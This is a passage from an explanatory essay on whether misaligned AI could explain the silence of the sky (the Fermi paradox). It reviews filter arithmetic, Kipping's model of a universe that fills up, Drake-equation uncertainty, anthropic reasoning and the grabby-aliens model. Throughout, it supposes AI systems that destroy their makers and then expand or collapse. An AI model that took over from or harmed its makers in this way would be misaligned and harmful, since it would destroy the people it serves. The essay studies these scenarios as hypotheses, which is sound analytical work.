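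(1 − q)^M ≈ e^(−Mq)

If there have been 10⁸ civilisations (M) and each has a one in 10⁸ chance of escaping the filter (q), the probability that none has expanded is 37%. If q is ten times larger, that probability falls to about 1 in 20,000. So for it to be plausible that none has expanded, the chance of escape must be below about one in 10⁸.

It is hard to shrink M enough to matter. Some civilisations are too young to have crossed the Galaxy, but even slow probes need less than 300 million years to cross it, so excluding those civilisations reduces M by only about 3%. If no civilisation arose in the first five billion years, M falls by half.

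The filter would have to be much more reliable to also explain why no probes have arrived from other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched a billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from 263,000 galaxies, and probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light from 388 million. If each of these galaxies had as many civilisations as Garrett gives for the Milky Way, between about 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ civilisations could have sent probes here.

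Armstrong and Sandberg list AI among the technologies that might destroy civilisations before they expand, but they doubt that it could do so every time. Some species might spread through their planetary system before developing the dangerous technologies. Others might launch probes only a few decades after gaining them. Such histories may be rare, but among 10¹³ civilisations even very rare ones should have happened.

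Hanson, Martin and colleagues reach a similar requirement by a different method in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They call civilisations "loud" if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, and "quiet" if they don't do all three. They estimate how common loud civilisations are, partly from how early in the universe's history humanity appeared, and then ask how many quiet ones there could be for each loud one.

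If quiet civilisations last a million years on average, we should expect even one other to have existed in our Galaxy only if fewer than about 1 in 10,000 civilisations turn loud. For us to expect one there now, the share must be below about 1 in 10 million. Garrett's 10⁸ quiet civilisations would require a share of about 1 in 10¹², because the number of quiet civilisations rises as the share that turn loud falls. The estimate assumes that evolution had to get through several steps that each normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* disputes this assumption.

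### Why a filter that stops most civilisations is too weak

Gavin Leech's rough figures for three silent routes add up to 27%. Suppose that each civilisation has a 27% chance of falling silent and that nothing else stops the rest. The chance that ten in a row all fall silent is

0.27¹⁰ ≈ 0.000002

or about two in a million. The table shows how quickly the requirement rises with the number of civilisations.

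| Civilisations | Chance that all fall silent, at 27% each | Chance that all fall silent, at 99% each | Reliability needed for an even chance of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 2 in a million | 90% | 93.3% |
| 100 | about 10⁻⁵⁷ | 37% | 99.3% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | 99.993% |
| 100 million | practically zero | practically zero | 99.9999993% |

A filter that stops 99% of civilisations would be a terrible danger to any civilisation facing it, but it could plausibly explain the silence of only a hundred or so. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) make the same point about self-destruction in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, arguing that it would do little to resolve the paradox if "only 99%" of civilisations destroyed themselves.

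### Differences between civilisations and causes they share

The calculation assumes that every civilisation has the same chance of falling silent, and that each one's fate is independent of the others'. Neither assumption is likely to be true, and correcting them changes the result in opposite directions.

If we know that civilisations differ, universal silence is less likely than the average suggests. Suppose that of ten civilisations, five have a 50% chance of falling silent and five have only a 4% chance. The average is still 27%, but the chance that all ten fall silent is now

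0.5⁵ × 0.04⁵ ≈ 0.000000003

which is about 640 times smaller than before. The safer civilisations are very unlikely to fail together, and the greater danger to the others doesn't make up for it. (If we knew only that each civilisation had an even chance of being of either kind, independently of the rest, the original answer would stand.)

Real civilisations probably differ, for instance in whether they settle a moon or automate their mines before they have advanced AI. If such differences gave one civilisation in a thousand a 50% chance of escaping the filter, and all the others were certain to fail, Garrett's inputs would still give about 50,000 expansions.

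Shared uncertainty works in favour of the AI hypothesis. We don't know that the chance of silent collapse is 27%, and whatever makes it higher on one planet might make it higher everywhere. Suppose that we give a 1% credence to the idea that silent collapse is a near-law of technology, which stops practically every civilisation, and otherwise keep the figure of 27%. The chance that ten civilisations all fall silent is then

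0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.000002 ≈ 0.01

The total stays near 1% however many civilisations we add, as long as the near-law has almost no exceptions. Sandberg and colleagues treat failures to detect aliens in the same way. Many observations can make up for individual failures, but not for a systematic reason why no civilisation is ever visible.

This is the best mathematical defence of the AI hypothesis, but it requires a cause that almost no civilisation escapes. A rule that held for 99.9% of civilisations would still let through 100,000 of Garrett's 10⁸. Wars and bad governments depend too much on local history to be that consistent. A better candidate would be something about intelligence itself, such as Raiden's suggestion that sufficiently advanced AI always breaks down. For that to work, the AI would have to break down after destroying its makers and before launching any probes.

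The sky could also be silent because no other civilisations ever arose. Suppose we had thought it 90% likely that ten others had arisen and 10% likely that none had, and had given a near-law that would stop all ten a 1% chance. The probability that ten arose and a near-law stopped them all would then be 1% of 90%, or 0.9%. Once we find the sky silent, it is about eleven times as likely that none arose as that a near-law stopped all ten, because 10% is about eleven times 0.9%.

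### Kipping's model of a universe that fills up

David Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, has calculated how few expansions it would take to fill the whole universe. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) extends Hart's and Tipler's arguments beyond our Galaxy and allows for the expansion of space. It models the spread of an "infection", meaning anything that propagates itself and leaves no observers like us in the regions it takes over. Kipping told Universe Today that this could be a colonisation programme, a pathogen or "AI-powered self-reproducing machines" (Williams, 2026, *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*). An expanding AI would therefore count if it prevented new civilisations from arising.

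The model has three parameters:

- λ, the rate at which infections start in each galaxy
- u, the speed at which they spread
- the earliest time at which one can start

A galaxy can become infected from within or from outside. Kipping works out the expected number of times each would have happened by now, X_self and X_wave. If events happen at random and we expect X of them, the chance that there are none is e^(−X). The share of galaxies that are infected today is therefore

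f = 1 − exp(−X_self − X_wave)

X_self is λ multiplied by the time since infections became possible. To find X_wave, Kipping takes each moment since then and calculates the greatest distance from which an infection starting then could have reached us by now. The number of galaxies within that distance, multiplied by λ, gives the rate at which infections that could have reached us were starting at that moment. Adding up these rates over time gives X_wave.

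The volume an infection fills is proportional to the cube of its speed, so infections ten times as fast can fill the universe from a thousandth as many starting points. Even at a tenth of the speed of light, an infection that started 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang would by now have reached roughly 3 million galaxies.

| Speed | Earliest start after the Big Bang | Infections needed to fill half the universe | The same, per star |
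|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion years | 1 in 240,000 galaxies | 1 in 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a million galaxies | 1 in 10¹⁷ |
| Nearly light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a billion galaxies | 1 in 10²⁰ |

The earlier start, 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, allows as much time for intelligence to evolve as the Earth has existed. The later start adds 2.8 billion years for rocky planets to form, based on the age of Kepler-444, an old star with five small planets.

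Filling 99.9% of the universe takes only ten times as many infections as filling half of it, because of the exponential in the formula. With the slow speed and the earlier start, about one star in 10¹⁶ would have to start an infection to fill 99.9%. The expansion of space slows the infections down, but they start in many scattered places, so none of them has to cross the whole universe. Kipping had expected the expansion to keep most galaxies out of each other's reach.

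With Garrett's inputs, a million galaxies would have produced about 10¹⁴ civilisations since the earlier starting date. If one in 10¹⁴ civilisations expanded, they would therefore fill half the universe, and if one in 10¹³ did, they would fill 99.9% of it. These rates are close to the requirement implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's count of galaxies. A half-full universe is compatible with our existence, since we could live in the empty half. The conclusion we should draw from living there depends on disputed rules for reasoning from one's own existence.

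Kipping kept the model simple, arguing that each extra parameter gives critics another assumption to attack. He assumed that galaxies are evenly spread and equally likely to start an infection, and that the rate of new infections is constant once they become possible. In the model, an infection takes over a galaxy instantly, then spreads in all directions at a constant speed. It never dies out or reaches a maximum range, and new observers can't arise where it has spread.

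The assumption that infections never die out matters most for the AI hypothesis. If expanding AIs usually collapsed after a few million years, new civilisations could arise in the regions they had left, and many more expansions would be compatible with what we see. But the first wave would still have to fail everywhere, including in its most distant colonies, and each colony would give something another chance to survive.

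Some engineers doubt that machines can copy themselves well enough to start such a wave. One is Marinko (2026, *What the Comments Taught Me*), a metallurgist who has spent a career in industrial processes. A factory that can make 99% of its own parts still has to import the other 1%, and it stops copying itself when those run out. If a probe carries a tonne of parts it cannot make and each copy needs 10 kilograms of them, it can produce only 100 copies, however much ore it finds. Computer chips look like the hardest part to make from local material.

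Marinko's readers replied that a probe could start with crude tools and use them to make better ones, as humans did. Marinko does not think this is impossible, but points out that nobody has worked out how many steps it would take or what each would require. If no civilisation could build a fully self-copying probe, that would be the kind of universal cause that seems necessary to explain the silence. This limit would also keep AIs from spreading, whether or not they had killed their makers, so it would be an alternative to the AI hypothesis as an explanation for the absence of visitors.

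### If civilisations are rare to begin with

All these calculations assume many civilisations. Sandberg and colleagues argue that we have no good reason to be confident there were any civilisations besides ours. They think the paradox comes from putting a single best guess into each term of the Drake equation and treating the product as well established.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates this with a made-up example. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life around a star, and each could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its average of 0.1 gives an average of one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion. The chance that such a galaxy is empty is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilisations, but a few crowded galaxies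 raise it, and half the draws give an expected number below about nine.

They then do the same for the real Drake equation. For most terms they choose a range and spread the probability evenly over its orders of magnitude, so a value between 0.01 and 0.1 is as likely as one between 0.1 and 1. The average lifetime of a civilisation, for example, could be anything from 100 years to 10 billion years.

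The fraction of suitable planets on which life starts has by far the widest range. It depends on how often life starts in a given volume of suitable material, how much of that material there is and how long it lasts. The time is uncertain by about three orders of magnitude. The volume is uncertain by at least 20 orders of magnitude, since life might need a whole ocean or only a thin film on warm rock. The rate could be uncertain by more than 100 orders of magnitude, because the first molecule able to copy itself may have needed many parts in the right order. A chain of 100 units of four kinds can be arranged in about 10⁶⁰ ways, and nobody knows how many of those chains could copy themselves.

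Sandberg and colleagues represent this with a bell curve over the logarithm of the expected number of times life starts on a planet. The median number is one, and the standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude. Life is therefore common in half of the draws from this curve, but in many others it is so rare that we should expect to be alone.

| What the estimate takes into account | Chance that we are alone in the Galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
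|---|---|---|
| Published guesses for each term, recombined at random | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| Their ranges, and no civilisation found among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| Their ranges, and no galaxy-wide civilisation in the infrared survey | 66% | 54% |
| Their ranges, and no settlement of our region of space | 99.6% | 85% |

Using its own ranges for the parameters of the Drake equation, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" finds an average of 27 million detectable civilisations in the Galaxy, but also a 52% chance that we are alone in it. So the expected number can be huge without giving us any reason to be surprised by the silence.

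The last row of the table is an unfair test of the AI hypothesis because its formula has no separate term for detectable civilisations that never settle other stars. Under the hypothesis, nearly all civilisations are of this kind. The row above is a fairer test, with a 50% chance that galaxy-wide civilisations are possible at all and a 1% chance that each civilisation becomes one.

When Sandberg and colleagues update their estimates to account for the lack of any sign of alien civilisations, nearly all the change is in how often life begins. Their median estimate for the fraction of planets with life drops by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while their median for how long civilisations last falls by at most a little more than half. They calculate the number of civilisations by multiplying several factors, and evidence that this number is small mostly lowers the estimate of whichever factor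 could most easily be tiny. If this analysis is right, it leaves little for misaligned AI to explain.

### How far to trust that result

The main criticism is that the result depends heavily on the extreme range for the origin of life. If we instead assume that life starts on between 1% and 100% of suitable planets, and keep the other ranges the same, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy drops from 52% to about 20%. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe drops to zero, because even with every factor at its lowest, there would be one detectable civilisation for every 10 million galaxies.

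Adding uncertainty in this method also tends to make it look more likely that we are alone, because a fraction cannot exceed one but can be arbitrarily small. If chemists proposed a new way for life to start, it might widen the range of possible rates and make life look rarer in the model, even though a new route should make life more likely.

These are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but they don't rule out life being extremely rare, because nobody has measured how often it starts. Its early appearance on Earth doesn't settle the question, as Hanson's five locks illustrate. In a blog post on the paper, also called *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg responds to the complaint that combining published guesses is "garbage in, garbage out". He argues that the guesses are probably too optimistic and cover too narrow a range, which should make it harder to conclude that we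 are alone, yet they still give a 30% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

A defender of the AI hypothesis can also object that the model assumes at least 1% of intelligent species become detectable, so its estimate of that share can't fall below 1%, however long we go without detecting anyone. Sandberg and colleagues accept that their conclusion could change if the fraction that become detectable were radically uncertain, or if the steps before our stage were uncertain by less than seven orders of magnitude. So the disagreement is partly about whether surviving AI could be as improbable as the assembly of the first living thing. It's easy to see how chemistry could make that assembly extremely improbable, because each extra part that has to be in the right place multiplies the odds against success. It's much less clear what could make a civilisation that unlikely to survive its AI.

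### What a partial filter could add

AI could still be responsible for part of the silence. Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, divide the Great Filter at humanity's present stage. They take the observable universe to contain about 10²² planets that could support life. If p is the chance that such a planet produces a civilisation like ours, and q the chance that this civilisation becomes visible across the universe, the expected number of visible civilisations is

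10²² × p × q

which, like Hanson's longer product, cannot be much more than one. The rarer civilisations like ours are, the less AI has to do.

| Chance that a planet reaches our stage (p) | Civilisations that reach it | Share that can become visible (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 10⁻²² | 1 | any |

If p is 10⁻²⁰, a filter that stops 99% of civilisations would complete the explanation. Rarity would account for 20 of the 22 orders of magnitude and AI for the other two. At Leech's figure of 27%, AI would account for only 0.14 of an order of magnitude, because nearly three quarters of civilisations would still get through.

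A 99% filter makes a decisive difference only if the number of civilisations that reach our stage is between about one and 100. If there were fewer, the sky would be silent anyway, and if there were many more, some would get through the filter. On Sandberg and colleagues' bell curve for the origin of life, each order of magnitude in the relevant region has a probability of about 0.8%, so the chance that the number falls within this range of two orders of magnitude is only about 1.5%.

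That trade-off assumes that p and q are independent, but Verendel and Häggström point out that they might not be, since some possible universes may be good at producing complexity at every level and others bad at it. They split p into the chance that simple life starts and the chance that it leads to a civilisation. If these and q are independent, finding simple life on another planet lowers the expected value of q, as Hanson argued. If all three must be equal, the same discovery raises it. They consider the second assumption too extreme, but it shows that easy early steps don't have to mean a later one is hard. For AI, independence seems a reasonable starting point, because it's not obvious why the chemistry that makes life common should also make AI safe.

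If every galaxy had even a few civilisations, the filter would have to stop almost all of them. With ten in our own Galaxy, a filter that stopped 93% of civilisations would have an even chance of stopping all ten. But the infrared survey covered about 100,000 galaxies, which at the same rate would have produced a million civilisations. For none of them to have filled its galaxy with swarms, each one's chance of doing so would probably have to be below about three in a million. AI could therefore be a less reliable filter, with the rarity of civilisations explaining the rest, only if most galaxies never produce a civilisation, or if something else stops the survivors from spreading.

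## What the silence implies for humanity's own risk from AI

People have drawn three conclusions about AI from the absence of visible alien civilisations. One is that AI destroys civilisations before they become visible, so it will probably destroy ours too. Another is that AI can't be very dangerous, because otherwise we would see the alien AIs that had replaced their makers. The third is that the absence gives us almost no evidence about AI. Choosing between them depends partly on what we can infer from our existence on a planet that nobody has taken over, and philosophers disagree about how to draw that inference.

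### Two rules for reasoning from your own existence

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as though you were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you also give each hypothesis weight in proportion to the number of observers who could be you if it were true.

Katja Grace devised a small example to show how the rules apply to the Great Filter, which Hanson retold in *Very Bad News* in 2010. The example has three possible worlds, equally likely at first, with three planets each. In each world, a filter stops two planets and the third colonises space. The worlds differ only in when the filter acts.

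| When the filter strikes | Planets that reach our stage | SIA | SSA, counting only our stage | SSA, counting colonists too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before life | 1 | 20% | 33% | 22% |
| Before intelligence | 1 | 20% | 33% | 22% |
| Before space colonisation | 3 | 60% | 33% | 56% |

Five planets reach our stage across the three worlds, and three of them are in the world with the late filter. Under SIA, that world therefore gets a probability of 3/5.

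The answer under SSA depends on who counts as an observer like you, which philosophers call the reference class. If it includes only civilisations at our stage, you learn nothing from being at our stage, because everyone in the class is at that stage in all three worlds. The last column also counts the colonists, assuming they are ten times as numerous as the members of one civilisation at our stage. One observer in 11 is then at our stage in the first two worlds, compared with three in 13 in the third. You are therefore about 2.5 times as likely to find yourself at our stage if the filter is late.

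SIA reliably gives the higher estimate of extinction risk that Grace reported in her thesis. So does a third rule, full non-indexical conditioning, under which you favour worlds where someone is more likely to have exactly your experiences. SSA usually does too, though not for every reference class. At most one of these rules can be right, but Grace argued that we should be more worried even if we don't know which.

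Hanson had adopted SIA partly because it blocks the older "doomsday argument". According to that argument, you would be surprisingly early in human history if trillions of people were still to come, so humanity will probably end soon. SIA cancels this because a long future also contains more observers, but it doesn't cancel the argument about the filter. As Grace explains in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*, the extra observers in a late-filter world are at our own stage, so SSA and SIA both favour that world. Hanson wrote that he had drastically increased his estimate of existential risk as a result.

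The argument has a gap, because many civilisations could be at our stage without a late filter if they all reached it at about the same time. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* (2020) considers a similar case, arguing that SIA favours universes in which life spreads from star to star, since these have more observers. Other civilisations would then be in our own Galaxy and roughly our age, and without a universal filter their colonists could arrive soon. But to explain the silence without a late filter, the civilisations' ages would have to match very closely. Probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross the Galaxy in a million years, a small fraction of 1% of the billions of years the civilisations took to evolve. If there really are many of them, a late filter seems the more natural explanation.

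The philosopher in that paper's title comes from a well-known objection to SIA. Suppose two physical theories fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. A philosopher who accepts SIA could say that the theory with more observers is almost certainly true and that no experiment is needed. Many people find that absurd, and Grace's argument relies on the same kind of step.

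### Why Grace thinks the argument points away from AI

SIA makes a disaster more likely only if the disaster stops expansion. In *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*, Grace lists two kinds of catastrophe that SIA does not make more likely. Some are too big, such as a change in the vacuum that destroyed the whole observable universe, because we would not be here if one had happened to anyone else. Others would leave someone or something able to colonise space, as an expanding AI would. Grace concludes that AI should worry us less, relative to other existential risks, than it otherwise would.

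This applies only to an expanding AI. A silent collapse caused by AI is a filter like any other, so SIA makes it more likely.

SSA gives a different answer about expanding AI. If the reference class includes everyone who will ever live, SSA favours futures with few observers, such as one in which an AI kills its makers and fills the Galaxy with unconscious machinery. Grace accepts that SSA makes such disasters more likely, for the same reason as in the doomsday argument, but warns that the result depends on the reference class. Whether the silence makes an AI takeover more or less likely therefore depends on which of two disputed rules one accepts.

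### Why we might not see a fast expansion coming

The objection that we would see alien AIs assumes that we would have time to see them. If an expansion starts d light-years away and spreads at a fraction v of the speed of light, its light reaches us before it does by

d × (1/v − 1) years

An expansion that started 100 million light-years away and travelled at 99% of the speed of light would be visible from here for only about a million years before it arrived. After that, nobody like us could evolve here.

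The same effect appears if we consider every place and time from which light could have reached us by now. Of the expansions that could have started there, a share v³ would already have reached us, and only the remaining 1 − v³ would be visible in the distance.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Warning from 100 million light-years away | Share we could see that have not yet reached us | Chance of an empty sky in the free half of a half-full universe |
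|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 million years | 99.9% | practically zero |
| 50% | 100 million years | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 11 million years | 27% | 77% |
| 99% | 1 million years | 3% | 98% |

The last column covers the case where expanding AIs have already taken half the universe and we live in the other half. If they spread at half the speed of light, we should almost certainly see some of them, but at 99% we should expect to see nothing. The silence is therefore strong evidence against slow, conspicuous expansion and very weak evidence against fast expansion.

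Readers of *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* disagreed about how much this helps. One calculated that an AI crossing the Galaxy at 99.9% of the speed of light would arrive only about 100 years after the light from its departure, so young civilisations would see an empty sky however common such AIs were. Another replied that if fast expansion were common, most of the universe would have filled up long ago, and few civilisations would arise as late as ours. Both points are correct. Fast expansion explains why we see nothing, but not why Earth was still unoccupied after 13.8 billion years. How surprising that is depends again on whether we should reason by SSA or SIA.

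### Grabby aliens

Hanson and colleagues build this selection effect into a model of "grabby" civilisations, which are loud and prevent others like ours from arising in the space they hold. An expanding AI would count as a grabby civilisation.

The model has three parameters. One is the speed of expansion. The other two, k and n, describe when grabby civilisations appear, because the chance that one has arisen in a given region by time t after the Big Bang is taken to be

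(t/k)ⁿ

The power n depends on the number of hard steps in evolution, meaning the very improbable ones. As with Hanson's five locks, these steps tend to be evenly spaced on the rare planets where they all succeed. Earth should be habitable for about 5.4 billion years. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, and about 1.1 billion years remain. A typical gap of 0.4 billion years between steps would imply 12.5 steps, and a gap of 1.1 billion years would imply 3.9. After some corrections, the paper uses a power of 6 and treats anything from 3 to 12 as plausible.

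"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Loudness" sets k, the constant that governs how often grabby civilisations arise, by assuming that humanity arose at a typical date for such a civilisation. It estimates their expansion speed from the fact that we see none in the sky, which would be unlikely if they expanded at less than about a third of the speed of light.

Hard steps make humanity look early. With six of them, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. Some small stars last about two thousand times as long as the Sun, so most civilisations should arise in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues explain our early date by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon have taken all the space, so a civilisation can arise in unclaimed space only before then.

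"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humanity's descendants expand, they should meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* rejects the grabby aliens model because grabby aliens from anywhere in our local group of galaxies would have reached us long ago. But the model predicts only about one grabby civilisation per million galaxies, so we should not expect one in a group as small as ours.

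If the model is right, the silence is no reassurance about AI, because our sky would look the same even if every grabby civilisation were an AI that had killed its makers. The model also leaves open what share of civilisations like ours turn grabby. When one of its authors asked on Twitter about humanity's chances of doing so, the median answer was about 1 in 2.5. If that chance is typical, civilisations like ours are extremely rare.

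The estimates of dates and distances rely heavily on the hard steps, which Mills and colleagues dispute in their reassessment of the hard-steps model. They argue that steps such as complex cells may have come late because the environment was not ready (it had too little oxygen, for instance), rather than because they were improbable. A step may also look unique because its first success blocked later attempts, or because other lineages that achieved it died out. If so, evolution would have kept pace with changes in the planet, and there may be no good reason to think humanity is early. The main evidence for grabby aliens would then disappear. The selection effect would remain, because it depends only on speed.

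Another problem, raised in the comments under Lewis's post, is why we aren't among the huge numbers of observers that expanding civilisations might contain. Under SSA, our not being among them is evidence against populous expanders, but not against expanding AIs with no experiences of their own. SSA therefore again favours one of the worst possibilities.

### How full a universe we should expect

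Kipping's model of a universe that fills up has no hard steps. For a given speed and starting date, the share of the universe that is still free is e^(−kλ), where λ is the rate at which expansions start and k is a constant (no relation to the k above). To apply SIA, Kipping assumes that civilisations like ours appear in proportion to λ, but only in the part that is still free. Their number is then proportional to

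λ e^(−kλ)

If λ is small, few civilisations arise, and if it is large, many would arise but there is hardly any room left for them. The number of observers like us is greatest when kλ = 1, which makes the universe about 63% full. The peak is fairly broad, since a universe that is 10% full has about a quarter as many such observers as one at the peak, and a universe that is 99% full has about an eighth.

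Kipping finds that under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), if we count only observers at our stage, our existence tells us almost nothing about how full the universe is, because observers like us must be in a part that is still unfilled. A version of the self-indication assumption (SIA) that counts moments of experience over all of time favours a high λ. Other civilisations would then be common now, but expansions would soon fill the remaining space. Kipping offers this only as a rough argument because it leaves out how stars form and die.

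Kipping also suggests that SIA supports the existence of such expansions. SIA favours a crowded universe, but we see an apparently empty one, and expansions that suppress observers would reconcile the two. He concedes that other explanations are possible. An obvious one is Grace's late filter, since a great many civilisations could reach our stage if almost none of them expanded.

His 63% figure depends on the assumption that a fixed share of civilisations expand, which follows from making the number of civilisations proportional to λ. If that share can vary, the self-indication assumption (SIA) favours a universe with many civilisations and very few expansions.

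### What a failed search says about survival

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, let the share vary. They write γ for the rate at which civilisations reach our stage, q for the chance that one goes on to expand between galaxies, and v for the speed at which it does so. The number of observers in our position is proportional to

γ e^(−γqv³s)

The first factor is how often civilisations like ours arise, and the second is the share of space still free for them. The constant s measures the volume and time in which expansions could have started.

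Nobody knows γ even to within a hundred orders of magnitude, so Olson and Ord give each order of magnitude the same prior probability, which means a density proportional to 1/γ. The 1/γ cancels the γ in front, and adding up what remains over all values of γ gives 1/(qv³s). Under SIA, we should therefore divide the prior probability of each q by q and that of each v by v³, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.

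The self-indication assumption (SIA) can shift probabilities greatly. If you start out thinking that expansion at 10% and 90% of the speed of light are equally likely, SIA makes you 99.9% sure of the slower speed. If you start out thinking that q, the chance that humanity or something it builds will expand, is equally likely to be 50% or 1%, SIA makes you 98% sure that it is 1%. Your overall estimate of that chance then falls from about 25% to 2%.

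A perfect search of the whole sky that found no expanding civilisations would exactly cancel the shift in v. SIA had favoured slow expansion, which should be visible from far away, so seeing none would push the estimate of v back up. But the search would not change q, because it limits only γ × q, the rate of expansions, and γ is so uncertain that the whole adjustment could fall on it. Finding some expanding civilisations would not change q either. The original estimate of q would be restored only if humanity itself began to expand, which Olson and Ord point out would be too late to guide us.

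They also divide q into separate hurdles, such as surviving until the technology exists and then choosing to use it. SIA makes us more pessimistic about each hurdle that every civilisation has to face, so we can't assume that the others just chose not to expand.

How much more pessimistic SIA makes us about a risk depends on how unsure we were of its size. If we already knew that 90% of civilisations survive the invention of nuclear weapons, SIA would not change that figure. If we thought the chance of avoiding a silent collapse from AI was equally likely to be 99% or 1%, SIA would make us 99% sure that it was 1%. SIA therefore raises our estimates most for poorly understood risks, including AI.

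A takeover by an expanding AI is different because it counts towards q. In the example above, if half of all expansions were by AIs that had replaced their makers, the chance of such a takeover would fall from about 13% to 1%. This supports Grace's view, but a much larger risk of never expanding replaces the risk of being conquered by an AI.

Without SIA, the silence gives us almost no reason for pessimism. If γ could lie anywhere across the 110 orders of magnitude that Olson and Ord mention as plausible, and we treat the silence as ordinary evidence, the probability that q is 50% rather than 1% falls only from 50% to 49.6%.

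Olson and Ord suggest a way to test their use of SIA. If their reasoning is sound, the practical speed limit for spacecraft should be surprisingly low, so projects that aim for a fifth of the speed of light should run into unexpected trouble. Success at much higher speeds would also discredit their pessimism about survival, but failure would be much less informative because ambitious engineering projects fail for many ordinary reasons. The shift in v is also weaker if existing surveys could already have found most expanding civilisations, which Olson and Ord leave as an open question.

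### How much depends on the prior

Verendel and Häggström ask what the silence does to q without using our own existence as evidence. They reason that any observer would find that their own planet had produced observers, however rare this was, though they accept that the matter depends on the dispute between SSA and SIA. With r for the chance that life starts, s for the chance that it reaches our stage and q for the chance that it then becomes visible, the probability that none of N suitable planets produces a visible civilisation is

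(1 − rsq)^N

They then try three different priors. We can use their rough figure of 10²² planets to work out how far the silence alone should move the expected value of q.

| Prior for r, s and q | Expected q before looking | Expected q given the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Any value from 0 to 1 equally likely, independently | 50% | about 4% |
| Any order of magnitude down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ equally likely, independently | 0.43% | about 0.42% |
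| The same, but all three must be equal | 0.43% | about 2 in 10 billion |

The first prior makes the silence look alarming, but it practically rules out life being extremely rare. It gives r a probability of only 10⁻⁵⁰ of being below 10⁻⁵⁰, a figure Verendel and Häggström consider far too small. The second prior gives substantial weight to life being that rare, and the silence then changes almost nothing. Its expected q is low even before the silence is taken into account, but only because most of the range consists of tiny values. The third prior leads to near-certain doom because it assumes that our future prospects are tied to how hard it was for life to reach our stage.

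None of these rows alone settles what the silence implies. The second seems closest to what we know about the origin of life, but its range for q is hard to defend. Nobody has a good reason to think that a civilisation's chance of surviving is as likely to lie between 10⁻⁹⁰ and 10⁻⁸⁹ as between 10% and 100%.

### Three conclusions from the same sky

The claim that AI is the filter, and so will probably destroy us, requires that many civilisations reached our stage, that nearly all of them stopped there, and that AI is what stopped them. The self-indication assumption (SIA) supports the first two conditions, but neither SIA nor the silence singles out AI from other universal hazards. Someone who accepts SIA should fear every poorly understood cause of silent collapse, including ones nobody has thought of.

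SIA may not even support a late filter if we accept all its implications. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* raises the possibility that we live in a computer simulation. Suppose one civilisation in a hundred survives and runs a million simulations of people like us. Nearly everyone with our experiences is then in a simulation, and SIA favours worlds where this happens. We would have reason to think we were simulated, but little reason to think civilisations outside the simulation usually fail. This is a serious problem for the argument from SIA to doom, though many will see it as another reason to distrust SIA.

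The absence of visible alien AI would show that AI is safe only if many civilisations had built advanced AI within view, and if their AIs could expand slowly enough for us to see them before they arrived. A reader of *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* pointed out that the same reasoning would make surviving AI impossible, since we see no expanding civilisations that survived their AI either. Even if all the assumptions hold, they rule out only expanding AI being common. AI could still cause civilisations to collapse without leaving signs we can see.

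For anyone who does not accept SIA, the best supported of the three views is that the silence is weak evidence either way about AI risk. This view requires only that we don't know how common civilisations are, and the uncertainty that Sandberg and colleagues describe is easily large enough. If it is right, we should base our estimate of AI risk on how AI systems behave and how well people can control them.

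We could infer more from the silence if biologists or astronomers showed that many civilisations had reached our stage near enough for us to see any expansion that followed. We would then have to conclude that something stops almost all of them, or that they expand in ways we can't see, but we still wouldn't know whether AI was responsible.
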